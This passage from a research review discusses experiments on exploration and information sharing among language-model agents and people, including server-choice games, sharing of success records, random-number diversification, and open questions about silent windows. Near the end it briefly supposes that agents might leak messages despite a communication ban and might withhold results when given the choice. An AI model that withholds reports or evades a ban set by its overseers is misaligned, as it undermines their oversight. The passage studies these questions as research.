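To test whether any agent would try A, Ezaki and colleagues set up a history in which all agents had gone to B for two rounds. Twelve agents were left, and A had just recovered. An agent that followed the others to B had a one in six chance of finishing, so it had little to lose by trying A. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of rules already in them, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. When the researchers added 69 words explaining how A could recover and used a more detailed layout for the report, Luna tried A 58 per cent of the time and Haiku 99 per cent.

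A few sentences about what was possible fixed this failure without changing anyone's incentives, so free-riding does not explain it. Before restricting what language-model agents share, a designer who sees them exploring too little should therefore check whether they know that exploring could lead to higher rewards.

Ezaki and colleagues then directly tested the value of sharing. In a second constructed history, one agent had just succeeded at A, and nine jobs and one round remained. The software either showed the record of that success to all nine agents or withheld it. Among agents that had read the explanation of how A could recover, showing the record reduced the percentage of the original sixteen jobs that missed the deadline from 34 to 14 per cent with Luna and from 30 to 19 per cent with Haiku.

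Even so, the agents left capacity unused when they shared. A could take six of the nine jobs and B two, so the group could finish eight. All nine Haiku agents went to A and finished six. The agents had identical information and could not see each other's current choices, so they had to choose independently. The best they could do was to each pick A with a probability of about 0.74, which would finish 7.40 jobs on average. The last round of a later run with five models gave these results.

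| Model | Jobs finished, record withheld | Jobs finished, record shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

Sharing the record helped Sol greatly and made little or no difference to the others, apart from a possible loss for Gemini that was not significant after correction. The comparison depends heavily on what agents do without the record. In this run, about half of Luna's and Haiku's agents chose A without it, more than in the earlier run with the same prompts, and that mixture spreads the jobs quite well. When Ezaki and colleagues cut A's capacity to three, sharing the record lowered Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because it drew nearly all the agents to a server that could no longer handle them all.

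Withholding the record is a poor remedy for this crowding, and the experiment includes a better one. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without explaining its purpose. When the nine agents had different numbers, Sol and Gemini each finished 7.25 jobs. When all nine had the same number, Sol finished 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped. Different numbers led agents in a group to make different choices while they all kept the useful information. Nakajima recommends this policy of sharing the evidence and diversifying the actions. The random numbers did not work for Haiku, which kept choosing A every time unless an explicit rule sent some agents to B.

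The experiment shows what happens when options fill up. None of this measures the gain from a silent window in Hu and Duan's sense, because their options never fill up.

### Models that settle too early on their own

Language models can under-explore even when they have nobody to learn from. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigns tasks to two peers over 50 rounds, and one peer is better than the other. The UCB rule mostly picks the better peer but occasionally tries the other. The language models typically chose one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. Across 30 runs, they sent the better peer either nearly all of their tasks or almost none.

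This changes the likely effect of a silent window. Hu and Duan's myopic agents stop exploring as soon as they find something above average, but language models may stop after a few rounds for no good reason. If ten of them worked apart, some would settle on the better peer and some on the worse, and pooling their records would then show which was better. If they shared from the start, an unlucky early record could lead them all to choose the worse one. Immorlica and colleagues apply the same principle by separating people who follow averages into small groups.

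The benefit of restricting communication depends on the agents not all settling on the same option. They split in this experiment, but Ezaki and colleagues' agents often chose unanimously when their prompts were identical. Copies of one model that get the same instructions may therefore all choose the same option even when they can't communicate. To get variety from restricting communication, an operator would have to give them different starting points, such as different lists of options to try first. A direct test would compare such a group with one that shares from the first round and with one that only gets better instructions on exploring.

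### What these experiments leave open

Hu and Duan's rule for far-sighted agents rests on the claim that people hide good finds until sharing can no longer hurt them. None of these experiments let a self-interested player decide when to reveal a reward, because the software controlled which results were shown. Hu and Duan's hotel simulation doesn't test the claim either, since it assumes that guests withhold. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) studies a related question in the laboratory, comparing a world in which only the discoverer may build on a discovery with one in which everyone may. It varies who may use a find, not when others learn of it.

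If people on an open platform post what they find in the first round out of habit or goodwill, the rule's gain in the example with ten agents and 51 rounds drops from more than 7 per cent to less than 2. An experiment could test whether they do by giving people a button that posts a verified result and recording how soon they press it after finding something excellent. It would need three versions of the platform, one that is always open, one that opens once, and one that also shows who has posted, because the threat of losing other people's reports might be enough by itself to make people post.

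Private payoffs are another gap, which Hoelzemann and Klein named as a subject for later work. Renault and colleagues predict that hiding results while leaving choices visible can raise exploration to about the planner's level or higher. With Hoelzemann and Klein's payoffs, a pair would then give up after roughly 216 seconds or more of combined failed trials, compared with 119 under open sharing. A laboratory experiment could detect this difference if the games lasted long enough. Two people exploring together would need 108 seconds to reach a combined 216, and about two in five games would last that long.

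Experiments have also not shown that a designer can keep people silent. Bernstein and colleagues' subjects were strangers at separate computers, so they had no way to communicate during the breaks. A fair test of a silent window would let participants talk through a private channel, perhaps at a small cost, and count how many do. Leaks would be easier to observe among language-model agents, because the experimenter can record every message, but whether the agents leak probably depends on how the instructions describe the ban.

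The tests with language models also don't require the exploring agent to give up much. Ilami and Heydari's agents gained by exploring, and Ezaki and colleagues' agents gave up little more than a one-in-six chance. The altered discovery game above would require a real sacrifice, and letting agents choose whether to report would add the motive to withhold. Ilami and Heydari's 1,080 episodes took about 216,000 calls to a small model, so a research group could easily afford to try this on several current models.
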